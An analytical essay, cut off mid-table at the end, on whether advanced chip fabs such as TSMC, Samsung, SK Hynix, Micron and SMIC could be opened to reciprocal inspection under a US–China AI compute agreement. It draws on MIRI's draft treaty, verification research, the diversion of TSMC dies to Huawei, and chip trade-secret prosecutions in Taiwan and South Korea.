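# Reciprocal Monitoring of Advanced Chip Factories Under a US–China Compute Agreement

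## Which factories would be monitored, and why China would ask for access

A compute agreement between states limits or monitors the computing power available for artificial intelligence. The United States and China have no such agreement. If they wanted one, each would need a way to check the other's compliance, and much of the work on that problem starts with hardware. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count those chips in data centres or at fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers.

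Counting chips at the fab is politically difficult because China is unlikely to admit inspectors to its own fabs while the most important foreign ones stay closed to inspection. Those belong to TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. One answer, which China has reasons to insist on, is reciprocal monitoring, in which each side opens comparable facilities to inspectors from the other side or from a common inspectorate. The chipmakers and their governments have reasons to resist this arrangement.

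### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip begins as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. A fab makes dozens of dies at once on a round wafer 300 millimetres across, which takes many hundreds of steps and around three months. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so Chinese fabs print their most advanced patterns with older machines in several passes, at higher cost and with more defects.

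Chipmakers closely guard their yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Without it, an inspector who has counted wafers does not know how many working chips they produced. If 60 large AI dies fit on a wafer, 10,000 wafers give 480,000 working dies at a yield of 80 per cent, but 240,000 at 40 per cent.

Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in other fabs. HBM is a stack of eight to sixteen memory dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon. It sits beside the logic die, and current AI chips cannot run at full speed without it because the logic die would spend much of its time waiting for data.

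A packaging plant mounts one or more logic dies and several HBM stacks on a thin layer that carries the wiring between them, then attaches the assembly to a base that connects to a circuit board. TSMC does much of this packaging itself in Taiwan. At least through 2025, it shipped wafers of AI chips there from its Arizona fab to be packaged.

Technicians test the dies on the wafer so that they do not attach costly memory to defective ones, and they test the finished package again before it goes to a server maker. Inspectors can identify AI chips more easily in the late stages of production. A logic fab may run phone processors and AI dies through the same machines, but a finished AI chip is easy to recognise from its large HBM capacity and its circuits for multiplying matrices.

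### Why check at the factory as well as in the data centre

Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in California that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development and has drafted an agreement for one. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres, because many data centres never train AI systems and the supply chain for chips has so few links that it is easier to secure. The two researchers' work also suggests that if inspectors watch only the large sites, a state that wants to cheat has a reason to spread its training across many small ones.

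Inspectors need a production count to tell whether chips are missing from a country's declared data centres. If the country's fabs and imports have supplied 500,000 AI chips since the agreement began, and its declared data centres hold 400,000, inspectors can ask about the other 100,000. Some will have failed, and others will be in warehouses or abroad.

Factory monitoring cannot account for chips that left the factory before monitoring began, and AI chips stay useful for several years. It also cannot show what anyone does with a chip, since most of the hardware that runs AI systems can also train them. It would therefore supplement data-centre inspection but could not replace it.

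### Who makes what, and where

TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips. Recent generations of Nvidia's AI chips used TSMC's five-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants support. Nvidia's newest designs use the next family, so a list of monitored plants would need regular revision.

| Firm | Part in AI chips | Main sites outside China and the US | Sites in the United States | Sites in China |
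|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | Logic dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and others; packaging | Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan, Kaohsiung; Kumamoto in Japan (older processes) | Phoenix, Arizona (advanced logic, with more fabs under construction) | Nanjing and Shanghai (older processes) |
| Samsung (South Korea) | HBM; some logic | Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek, Cheonan | Austin and Taylor, Texas (logic) | Xi'an (flash storage); Suzhou (packaging) |
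| SK Hynix (South Korea) | HBM | Icheon, Cheongju | West Lafayette, Indiana (HBM packaging, not yet in operation at last report) | Wuxi (ordinary memory); Dalian (flash storage) |
| Micron (United States) | HBM | Hiroshima in Japan; Taichung in Taiwan; Singapore | Boise, Idaho; Manassas, Virginia | Xi'an (packaging and testing) |
| SMIC (China) | Logic dies, including Huawei's | None | None | Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen, Tianjin |
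| Huawei-linked fabs (China) | Logic and memory, at an early stage | None | None | Mainly Shenzhen; press reports describe the links, and ownership is often unclear |
| CXMT (China) | Ordinary memory; HBM in development | None | None | Hefei, Beijing |
| YMTC (China) | Flash storage; reported plans for HBM | None | None | Wuhan |

The foreign-owned plants in China make little difference. Chinese authorities already have jurisdiction over them, but none makes leading AI logic dies or HBM. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi comes closest because it makes DRAM, and the memory dies in an HBM stack are also a kind of DRAM.

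Three firms supply almost all HBM. The market-research company Counterpoint estimated that SK Hynix had 62 per cent of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 per cent and Samsung 17 per cent. Samsung has since begun selling a newer generation of HBM, so its share in 2026 is probably higher.

Output is harder to estimate, because neither government publishes a count of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line, including dies already in stock. Each 910C contains two dies, which explains only part of the gap between the estimates. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that his company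 had shipped six million Blackwell processors in roughly a year, apparently counting each die separately. Even the upper end of Huawei's 2026 plan is only about a quarter of that earlier Nvidia total, and each Nvidia die is considerably faster. Including Google's and Amazon's chips, which TSMC also makes, would widen the gap.

These plans and claims date from 2025 and don't measure what the fabs made in 2026. There is little doubt that China is behind, though. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export policy at the time, which is a reason to treat his estimate of the lag with caution.

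Much of China's computing power also comes from chips made outside Chinese fabs. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting data centres overseas and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. That leaves around 60 per cent for domestic chips and legal imports. New American rules of 16 November target overseas rentals, and legal imports are shrinking too. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. If China loses these sources, its own fabs will supply a growing share of its compute, and American negotiators will have more reason to want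 those fabs' output counted.

### Why China would ask for the same

The claim that China would demand access to foreign fabs is an inference from what each side would learn. No public Chinese statement of such a demand is known.

If inspectors entered only the fabs of SMIC, CXMT and the companies around Huawei, Washington would learn China's output, but Beijing would learn nothing from the inspections about the larger output of the fabs that supply American companies. Beijing could still read TSMC's monthly revenue reports and Nvidia's accounts, but those give only financial totals for many products combined, and American analysts already have similar filings from SMIC. If the agreement capped production, China would have to prove its own compliance to inspectors while taking the other side's on trust. Few governments would sign such an agreement, least of all one that expects the other side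 to use what it learns to design the next round of export controls.

Both governments use the language of reciprocity. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in November 2026 that cooperation on narcotics, migration and online fraud could deepen on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Nine days earlier, Bessent had spoken of a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity". Neither man was talking about chip factories, so the phrases are weak evidence for what China would want there.

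Beijing might instead trade access to its fabs for relief from export controls, insist on data-centre checks alone, or refuse foreign inspectors whatever the United States offered. The United States could not grant equal access by itself, because most of the fabs in question are in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

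The two governments are talking about AI, but not about monitoring chip factories. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). An earlier attempt produced only one meeting, in Geneva in 2024. China's commerce ministry said the first session of the new talks took place in September as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it.

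Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese text as saying "in November". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who welcomed dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A joint inspectorate with access to American fabs would be hard to reconcile with that position.

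Chip production does not appear in either of two accounts of what the US and China wanted from the November exchange. Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice. The last topic is relevant to who would sit on any future inspectorate.

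Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the meeting contained that understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The dialogue session was separate from the presidents' meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave its date as the 27th, evidently of November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. There is no confirmation that it took place or of what it covered.

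Neither government is known to have officially proposed monitoring fabs. Chips have instead been a trade grievance between them. China's commerce ministry said that the American rules of 16 November broke understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are still to be decided.

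## The case for opening every advanced fab on equal terms

The detailed case for monitoring fabs comes from researchers, most of whom want binding limits on AI development and have worked out what checks governments would need for those limits. They argue that chip production is much easier to monitor than chip use, and that a chip with a record from the factory onwards is hard to hide later. There are both fairness and technical reasons to cover every fab on the same terms.

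### Starting the record at the factory

An AI chip is made over several months in a few known buildings. After that it could be almost anywhere, because owners resell chips and move them across borders. If inspectors record a chip's serial number at the packaging plant, they can ask its owners to account for it for as long as it works, instead of having to find it after it has left.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways of keeping such a record. Inspectors could count the chips in data centres and install cameras to check that none leave, which requires access but no new technology. Alternatively, servers in known places could send signals to each chip and use the delay in its reply to calculate how far away it could be at most. That method depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the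 key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Both methods fail if someone can divert chips from the supply chain before they are recorded.

Factory monitoring would fill gaps in the other ways of detecting hidden chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods and suggests how a cheating state might evade each. Customs records, for instance, show imports of AI chips, but a state can get round them by making its own, as China is moving towards doing anyway. Spying might reveal a secret stockpile, but a government may keep quiet about what its spies find, because an accusation can expose the source (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*). Reporting an inspector's findings would not expose a secret source.

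The technical reason for covering every fab is that records from only some of them may not show where unregistered chips came from. Suppose inspectors watch SMIC but not TSMC, and then find 5,000 unregistered chips in a Chinese data centre. The chips could have come from a hidden Chinese production line or from smugglers who bought them abroad, and records from Chinese fabs alone would not help settle which. Inspectors looking for missing American chips would have no production record at all.

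### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the idea in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains complete articles and notes on precedent and feasibility. They fear that AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction, so the draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. They accept that no government is ready to sign it. The parts on factories could still serve a more modest compute agreement.

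Article III creates an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and the budget, and it approves challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. It acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council coordinates the inspections and has a division for chip tracking and manufacturing. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's Director-General can change some rules, including the training limits, for thirty days without the Council's approval, but cannot change the rules on factories.

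The Council may invite other states to its debates and show them sensitive information, and it may later admit new members. Until it admits them, South Korea and Japan would have no vote on how inspectors treat the fabs in their own countries.

Under Article VI, monitoring starts with the fabrication of HBM and logic dies and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. It then follows each chip through sale and transfer until someone installs it in a declared cluster, which the draft defines as any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The article applies to plants "potentially producing" AI chips as well as those already making them. On a broad reading, that would include advanced fabs that now make only phone processors.

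A processor might combine a logic die from Tainan with memory from Icheon. Inspectors would record both parts at the fabs and the finished product at the packaging plant. Under Article V, which covers chips already in use, a government would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved the processor, and inspectors could watch the move. The government would also list the processor in a register of clusters, which it would update at least every 90 days. If the processor broke, it would still count as a working chip until inspectors had certified its destruction.

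Where monitoring is not feasible or not in place, AI chip production must stop until the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable. This gives governments a reason to grant equal access, because a fab that inspectors cannot enter would have to stop making AI chips.

However, the clause fits awkwardly with the vetoes. On a literal reading, either Council member could block the declaration that lets a fab resume production. Beijing could hold up Nvidia's supply by finding fault with the monitoring at TSMC, and Washington could do the same to Huawei's supply from SMIC. Although both would have the same right, the United States would have far more output at risk.

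Article VI also sets different rules for chips and chipmaking equipment. Sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, while transfers of chipmaking equipment need the Council's consensus, even within one country. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that AI chips are useful for a few years, while a fab can keep producing for many. They worry that a country might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

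In practice the United States would keep its power to stop EUV machines from reaching China. China would gain a matching power to block ASML machines bound for fabs in Arizona, or in South Korea if that country joined. An American negotiator might object to this more than to the inspections.

Finally, the Council may cap the world's annual output of AI chips. The cap would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but would prevent a party from building up stocks or spare capacity before leaving the agreement. Neither power could impose a cap without the other's consent. The article gives no formula for dividing the total between countries. Dividing it by current market share would fix China's output at a small fraction of TSMC's, so the formula would probably be one of the hardest parts to negotiate.

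Scher and colleagues leave out most of what a chipmaker would want to know. They leave the monitoring methods and the definitions of an AI chip and a production facility to annexes that they did not write. They defend this by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries settled the details of inspection separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That is a reasonable way to draft a treaty, but it means nobody can yet judge from the text whether TSMC or SMIC could accept the inspections.

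### What inspectors would check, and at what cost in secrets

Wasil and colleagues come closest to describing an inspector's work inside a fab. Inspectors could tell what kinds of chip a plant can make from whether it has EUV machines, and could estimate an upper limit on its output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. They could also take sample chips partway through production to check for any circuits that an agreement requires.

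An upper limit is much less useful than a count. With 60 large AI dies per wafer and an 80 per cent yield, a plant that can process 20,000 wafers a month could make up to 960,000 working AI dies, or none if it spent the month on phone processors. The test for EUV machines is even weaker in China because SMIC makes its most advanced chips without them.

Other researchers look for evidence that requires less access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes the complete shutdown of a fab, which other countries could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. Those signs would help little if a fab stopped making AI dies but kept making phone chips, as Article VI would allow. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that specialists could take finished chips apart to learn how well they perform. This could show whether a chip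 breaks a performance limit, and no one would have to enter the fab, but it would not show how many chips the fab had made.

Harack and colleagues also want fab checks to confirm that the hardware matches its expected design. If an agreement relies on chips to report their own location or use, each side must be sure that the other has not built in a way to switch the reporting off. Inspectors would then need to compare chips with their design files, which hold Nvidia's or Huawei's secrets as well as the fab's. Harack and colleagues offer this as an outline of the problem and do not claim that it is a workable plan.

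Scher and colleagues are the most confident about feasibility. They call monitoring of existing production "quite feasible" because the supply chain is narrow and a secret copy would be hard to build. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious a year earlier. They thought most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research, and they listed tracking the chip supply chain among the tasks governments should start early. Harack and colleagues expect that governments could verify rules for computation in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but this estimate does not cover fabs.

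These judgements are not independent, because Aaron Scher is an author of three of the four works and Peter Barnett worked on both the MIRI draft and the paper by Wasil and colleagues. No one is known to have tried this kind of monitoring in a working fab.

The MIRI draft's own limits also cast doubt on its confidence. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ calculations. At the same rate, 6,000 chips of that speed would take about two days. A fab could hide that many by understating its yield by one percentage point on 10,000 wafers, since those wafers carry 600,000 dies. To detect this, inspectors would have to watch rejected dies being destroyed or check the test results themselves, and either would bring them close to the yield figures that chipmakers guard.

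Monitoring the memory makes this kind of cheating harder. Six thousand hidden dies would need tens of thousands of HBM stacks, which someone would have to divert from another company's plant. An agreement that permitted larger training runs could also tolerate larger errors in the count. Feasibility still depends heavily on how many missing chips the parties will accept.

The advocates say less about the secrets that inspections could expose. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan, but judge both worth accepting to avoid extinction. Readers who think extinction is unlikely will weigh these drawbacks differently. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by limiting inspectors' access. In their example, an inspector can rule out a forbidden training run without learning what a company's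 computers are doing, but this approach has no obvious equivalent on a production line.

Harack and colleagues treat the conflict between openness and security as the central political problem for some AI agreements. Their main remedy is privacy-preserving computation, which can prove that a calculation obeyed a rule without revealing the data. This could protect a fab's electronic records, but not what an experienced engineer could learn by walking past the machines.

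### Does the "golden rule" apply to two powers?

Advocates of equal access can appeal to an arms control principle that Jonathan Tucker, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, called the "golden rule" of multilateral treaties: rights and obligations "must apply equally to all participating states". In *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, Tucker wrote that if the United States wanted to inspect biotechnology plants in Russia and Iran, it had to accept the same inspections on American soil. The United States rejected that system in 2001, partly to protect trade secrets.

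Tucker was writing about a negotiation in which 56 countries had to reach consensus. A single rule for everyone is the natural solution there, because no one can strike a separate bargain with each participant. Two governments can more easily trade different kinds of concessions. China, for example, might open SMIC in return for lithography machines without asking for access to TSMC's fabs.

Some nuclear treaties set equal terms and others do not. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while the rest give them up and accept inspections, and 191 states have joined it. States do, then, accept unequal duties when they think the bargain is worth it. But China is one of the five favoured states under the NPT, and it would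 be strange for Beijing to accept the weaker position in a chip agreement that cannot succeed without its signature.

That dependence is the best reason to think the rule applies here too. Neither the United States nor China can force the other to sign, and each can build AI systems that the other fears. Scher and colleagues made them equal on the Council for the same reason. They also warn, in a note on data centres, that unequal inspection methods could weaken the agreement if parties saw them as unfair. Article VII lets inspectors use gentler methods at sensitive data centres, such as those of intelligence agencies, but Article VI has no such provision for fabs.

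The rule fits less well with where chips are made. Tucker had in mind plants on American soil, which the US government could open by changing its own law. In a chip agreement, most of the plants China would want to see belong to companies in Taiwan and South Korea. The MIRI draft would give China and the United States equal rights, but South Korea would open some of the world's most valuable fabs without getting a vote. The draft falls short of what Tucker described because it treats only the two leading powers as equals.

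Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need an international agreement in the short term if strong export controls and very good cybersecurity preserved its lead. They add that export controls make monitoring easier, because fewer governments then hold large numbers of AI chips. An American official could accept most of the argument for tracking chips and still prefer to keep China short of them.

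### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

That course depends on export controls working, and they failed on a large scale at TSMC. The US has restricted Huawei's chip supply since 2020. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. According to PhoneArena, TechInsights told TSMC about the die, and TSMC informed the US Commerce Department. TSMC matched the die to a design it was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, and stopped shipping to it. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

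It is uncertain how many dies reached Huawei. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million of the logic dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher who follows Chinese AI, put the number at almost 3 million, according to TechSpot. Neither TSMC nor the US government is known to have published a count, so the lower figure depends on the word of unnamed officials.

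The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis described a much smaller diversion of thousands of advanced wafers, compared with tens of thousands that SMIC had processed for Huawei. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, at 60 dies per wafer, 2 million dies would take more than 33,000 wafers even if every die worked, while 9,000 wafers would produce at most 540,000 dies.

If the officials were right, two million dies were diverted, enough for a million of Huawei's newer 910C processors before any losses in packaging. That is five times Jeffrey Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's output for 2025. Bloomberg's account of Huawei's plans for 2026 includes dies already in stock. Some of those may have come from TSMC, in which case the plans overstate what Chinese fabs can make.

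Inspectors at TSMC could have recorded how many wafers carried the Sophgo design and where the dies went. They might also have questioned the order because, as TechSpot observes, it was for a complex and expensive AI chip and came from a small company known mainly for its links to a maker of cryptocurrency-mining equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that fabs have significant visibility into the chips they make, and TSMC presumably did here. Yet TSMC either did not know who the real customer was or did not ask enough questions. An inspector with the same order book could also have failed to identify the customer, unless the rules required proof of where each die would end up.

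If both countries had joined the agreement in the MIRI draft, Huawei could have ordered from TSMC openly, with a presumption of approval, as long as inspectors could follow the chips into declared data centres. The United States would have given up a ban that Huawei evaded and gained a record of what Huawei bought. Officials who mainly want to know China's total computing power might welcome this, but those who want to keep that total down would not.

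Washington can also tighten its supervision of TSMC without admitting Chinese inspectors. TSMC depends on American technology, which brings it under US export rules. In November 2024 the United States ordered it to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The Dutch technology site Tweakers later relayed a Reuters report that TSMC might face a fine of $1 billion or more, though no such penalty is known to have followed. The Huawei case is therefore good evidence for monitoring TSMC, but it supports reciprocal monitoring only if China demands access to TSMC in exchange for opening SMIC. Washington would then get a count of SMIC's output, for which it now relies on estimates that differ severalfold.

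## The chipmakers' and their governments' case against foreign inspectors

No public record shows TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron responding to the idea of Chinese inspectors in their fabs. The best guide to their likely objections is how they and their governments have guarded chip secrets. Courts in Taiwan and South Korea have given leakers multi-year prison sentences, and in 2021 the Asian firms withheld information even from the United States, a friendly country whose technology they depend on.

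The chipmakers and their governments would probably argue mainly that inspections could weaken export controls. Those controls deny China the machines and some of the knowledge needed to make the most advanced chips, and Chinese inspectors who spent weeks in a Taiwanese fab might take part of that knowledge home. The size of this risk depends on how much someone can learn about a manufacturing process without working on it.

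### What a fab keeps secret

A fab's most valuable secret is usually its process recipe. Samsung's recipe for one generation of DRAM listed about 600 steps, with the equipment and conditions for each, according to Son, Lee and Kim (2026), in *China’s CXMT Stole Samsung’s Semiconductor Technology*. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won, about $1.2 billion, developing that generation. Engineers find the right conditions by processing test wafers, measuring the results and trying again. A rival that has the recipe can skip many of the failed attempts.

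The choice and arrangement of machines are also sensitive, because they show which steps are slow or difficult. In 2023, South Korean prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of stealing blueprints to build a copy of a whole plant in China, a charge the defendant denied, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*.

Yield matters to competitors because it largely determines cost. Suppose a processed wafer costs $20,000 and carries 60 AI dies. At a yield of 80 per cent, each working die costs about $417, and at 40 per cent it costs about $833. A customer who knew the yield could bargain harder, and a rival would know how far it could cut its own prices.

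TSMC also holds its customers' secrets, and some of those customers compete with each other, as Nvidia and AMD do. It needs their design files to make their chips, and their order volumes can show months in advance which products they expect to sell. An inspector who saw Nvidia's orders would learn about Nvidia's plans as well as TSMC's output.

### What an inspector could learn by looking, reading and talking

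Visitors to a modern fab see little of the manufacturing process, because wafers travel between machines in sealed carriers, the machines work on them in closed chambers, and software holds the settings. Visitors can see which companies' machines the fab uses, how many there are and how they are arranged. Someone who has worked in a fab could estimate from the mix of machines which steps take the most effort, but would not learn the settings unless a screen or document showing them was in view.

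In 2012, South Korean prosecutors charged six employees of the Korean unit of Orbotech, an Israeli maker of inspection equipment, with photographing circuit diagrams of unreleased television panels at Samsung and LG display plants, according to The Korea Times' *Korea launches probe into multinational firm over TV display tech leaks* (2012). The employees had come to check faults in their company's equipment, which put them in a position rather like an inspector's. An editorial in The Korea Times (2012) repeated the allegation that they hid memory cards in their shoes, belts and wallets, but expressed relief that the crucial process know-how had not leaked. The court later acquitted Orbotech and fined one employee $10,000, according to Globes' *Orbotech acquitted of Korean industrial espionage charges*. Even on the prosecutors' account, then, the employees obtained diagrams but not the process.

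Records hold much more, as a recent case at TSMC illustrates. Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer there before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron is a Japanese company that sells many of its chipmaking machines to TSMC. Between 2023 and 2025, Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for data on the performance of etching machines, which cut patterns into the wafer. Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*, reported that he wanted to help his new employer win orders for TSMC's most advanced processes. At one meeting at TSMC's headquarters in August 2023, a TSMC engineer opened a file on the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop, according to the news site Domino Theory.

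TSMC noticed unusual access to confidential files and filed a criminal complaint in July 2025. Prosecutors charged Chen and others the next month. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three TSMC engineers to six, three and two years. Taiwan's Supreme Court made the two longest sentences final on 30 July (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). The lower court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but suspended the fine on condition that the subsidiary pay the same amount to TSMC and the treasury. TSMC said the secrets went no further than Tokyo Electron and the subsidiary. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company itself took part (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*).

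Tokyo Electron knows its own etching machines as well as anyone, yet its salesman still wanted TSMC's files. This suggests that a visitor could not have learned what was in them by watching the machines run. It also means that an inspector with access to a database of such files could do serious damage without ever entering the clean room.

Conversation is harder to control than either. Engineers can explain why a step exists, which faults it prevents and what they tried before it. Jeongku Choi of Counterpoint Research credits engineers hired from abroad with helping Chinese chipmakers overcome significant technical difficulties. He thinks their experience matters more because export controls limit the machines those firms can buy. An inspector who found 300 wafers missing from the count would have to ask the fab's engineers to explain, and a full answer might reveal why a step had failed.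 Over repeated visits, an inspector would also learn which engineers were worth recruiting.

### Why inspection would conflict with export controls

Export controls keep both EUV machines and HBM out of China. The United States bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling HBM there, and no Chinese company yet makes it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). American rules also cover technical knowledge, and since 2022 they have restricted what American citizens may do for advanced Chinese fabs. If Chinese inspectors could enter TSMC's fabs, Washington would be letting Chinese officials see EUV machines in use while keeping them from SMIC.

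Some of what the inspectors learned would be of little use at home. Knowing how TSMC runs an EUV machine does not help much in a fab that has none. Methods for thinning memory dies and bonding them into an HBM stack would be easier to apply because those steps do not need EUV, although some manufacturers use it to make the dies. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, still lags in yield and in HBM, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), so SK Hynix's stacking methods would be useful to it.

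Inspectors can recognise AI chips most easily in the late stages of production, so they would want to spend time in the packaging and HBM plants. This is a problem for advocates of monitoring, because a Chinese competitor might gain more from information leaked from those plants than from the EUV area of a logic fab.

A cap on AI chip production would limit what China could do with the knowledge while the agreement lasted, but Chinese fabs could still use better methods to make permitted chips more cheaply, or to make phone processors and ordinary memory. If the agreement collapsed, they would keep what they had learned. The MIRI draft's limits on transfers of chipmaking machines would not prevent this. Son and colleagues argue similarly that once a foreign production line uses a stolen technology, a severe sentence years later does little to restore the old position.

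### What CXMT could do with Samsung's recipe

South Korean prosecutions over CXMT offer the best evidence of how much a written recipe can help a new chipmaker. CXMT began in Hefei in May 2016 and hired Samsung engineers for at least twice their old pay. In September 2016 one of them, a process engineer called Park, copied Samsung's 18-nanometre recipe by hand onto 12 pages of notes and took them out of the company. Samsung was the only company mass-producing DRAM of that generation when CXMT began, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*. Prosecutors said the notes covered equipment specifications, the order of the steps and ways to raise yield, according to a Reuters report carried by 96.3 Jack FM.

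Much of what is known about the next stage comes from Jeon, who worked at Samsung for 28 years and then managed equipment investment at CXMT. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) relays his account. CXMT's first attempt at a recipe was poor, but after Park arrived the company quickly completed all 615 steps and hardly changed their order again. In 2018 it ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once. Jeon said no company would take such a risk without a recipe it knew would work. If Park's notes covered all 615 steps, each page held about 51 of them, and a trained person could carry notes that short out of a building unnoticed.

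Yet CXMT did not mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, seven years after Park made his notes. Prosecutors believe that its engineers took Samsung products apart to check the leaked information and ran manufacturing tests, according to Asia Business Daily. They also say that CXMT obtained technology from SK Hynix and kept modifying what it had to suit Chinese plants. CXMT spent some of those seven years building the company and its fabs, so the delay does not precisely measure what the notes left out. It still suggests that a recipe saves an experienced team time but cannot replace the team's expertise.

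Most of the other defendants say that they did not know the recipe was stolen, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from experience and memory. If they are right, the people CXMT hired mattered more than the notes. That would make inspectors less dangerous, since they would visit for a few days rather than spend years solving CXMT's problems.

Jeon's testimony calls for some caution because he denied the charges throughout his first trial and changed his account on appeal, where the court counted his evidence in a related case in his favour. The court also found that he was not directly involved in developing the chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*, so he is a better witness to what CXMT bought than to how its engineers completed the recipe. The prosecutors' estimate of the damage, 5 trillion won of lost Samsung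 sales in 2024 alone, is also uncertain. They based it on changes in market share, and CXMT might have won some of those sales anyway with government money and lower prices.

The Korean courts have nonetheless treated the leak as a grave crime:

| Defendant | Role at CXMT | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
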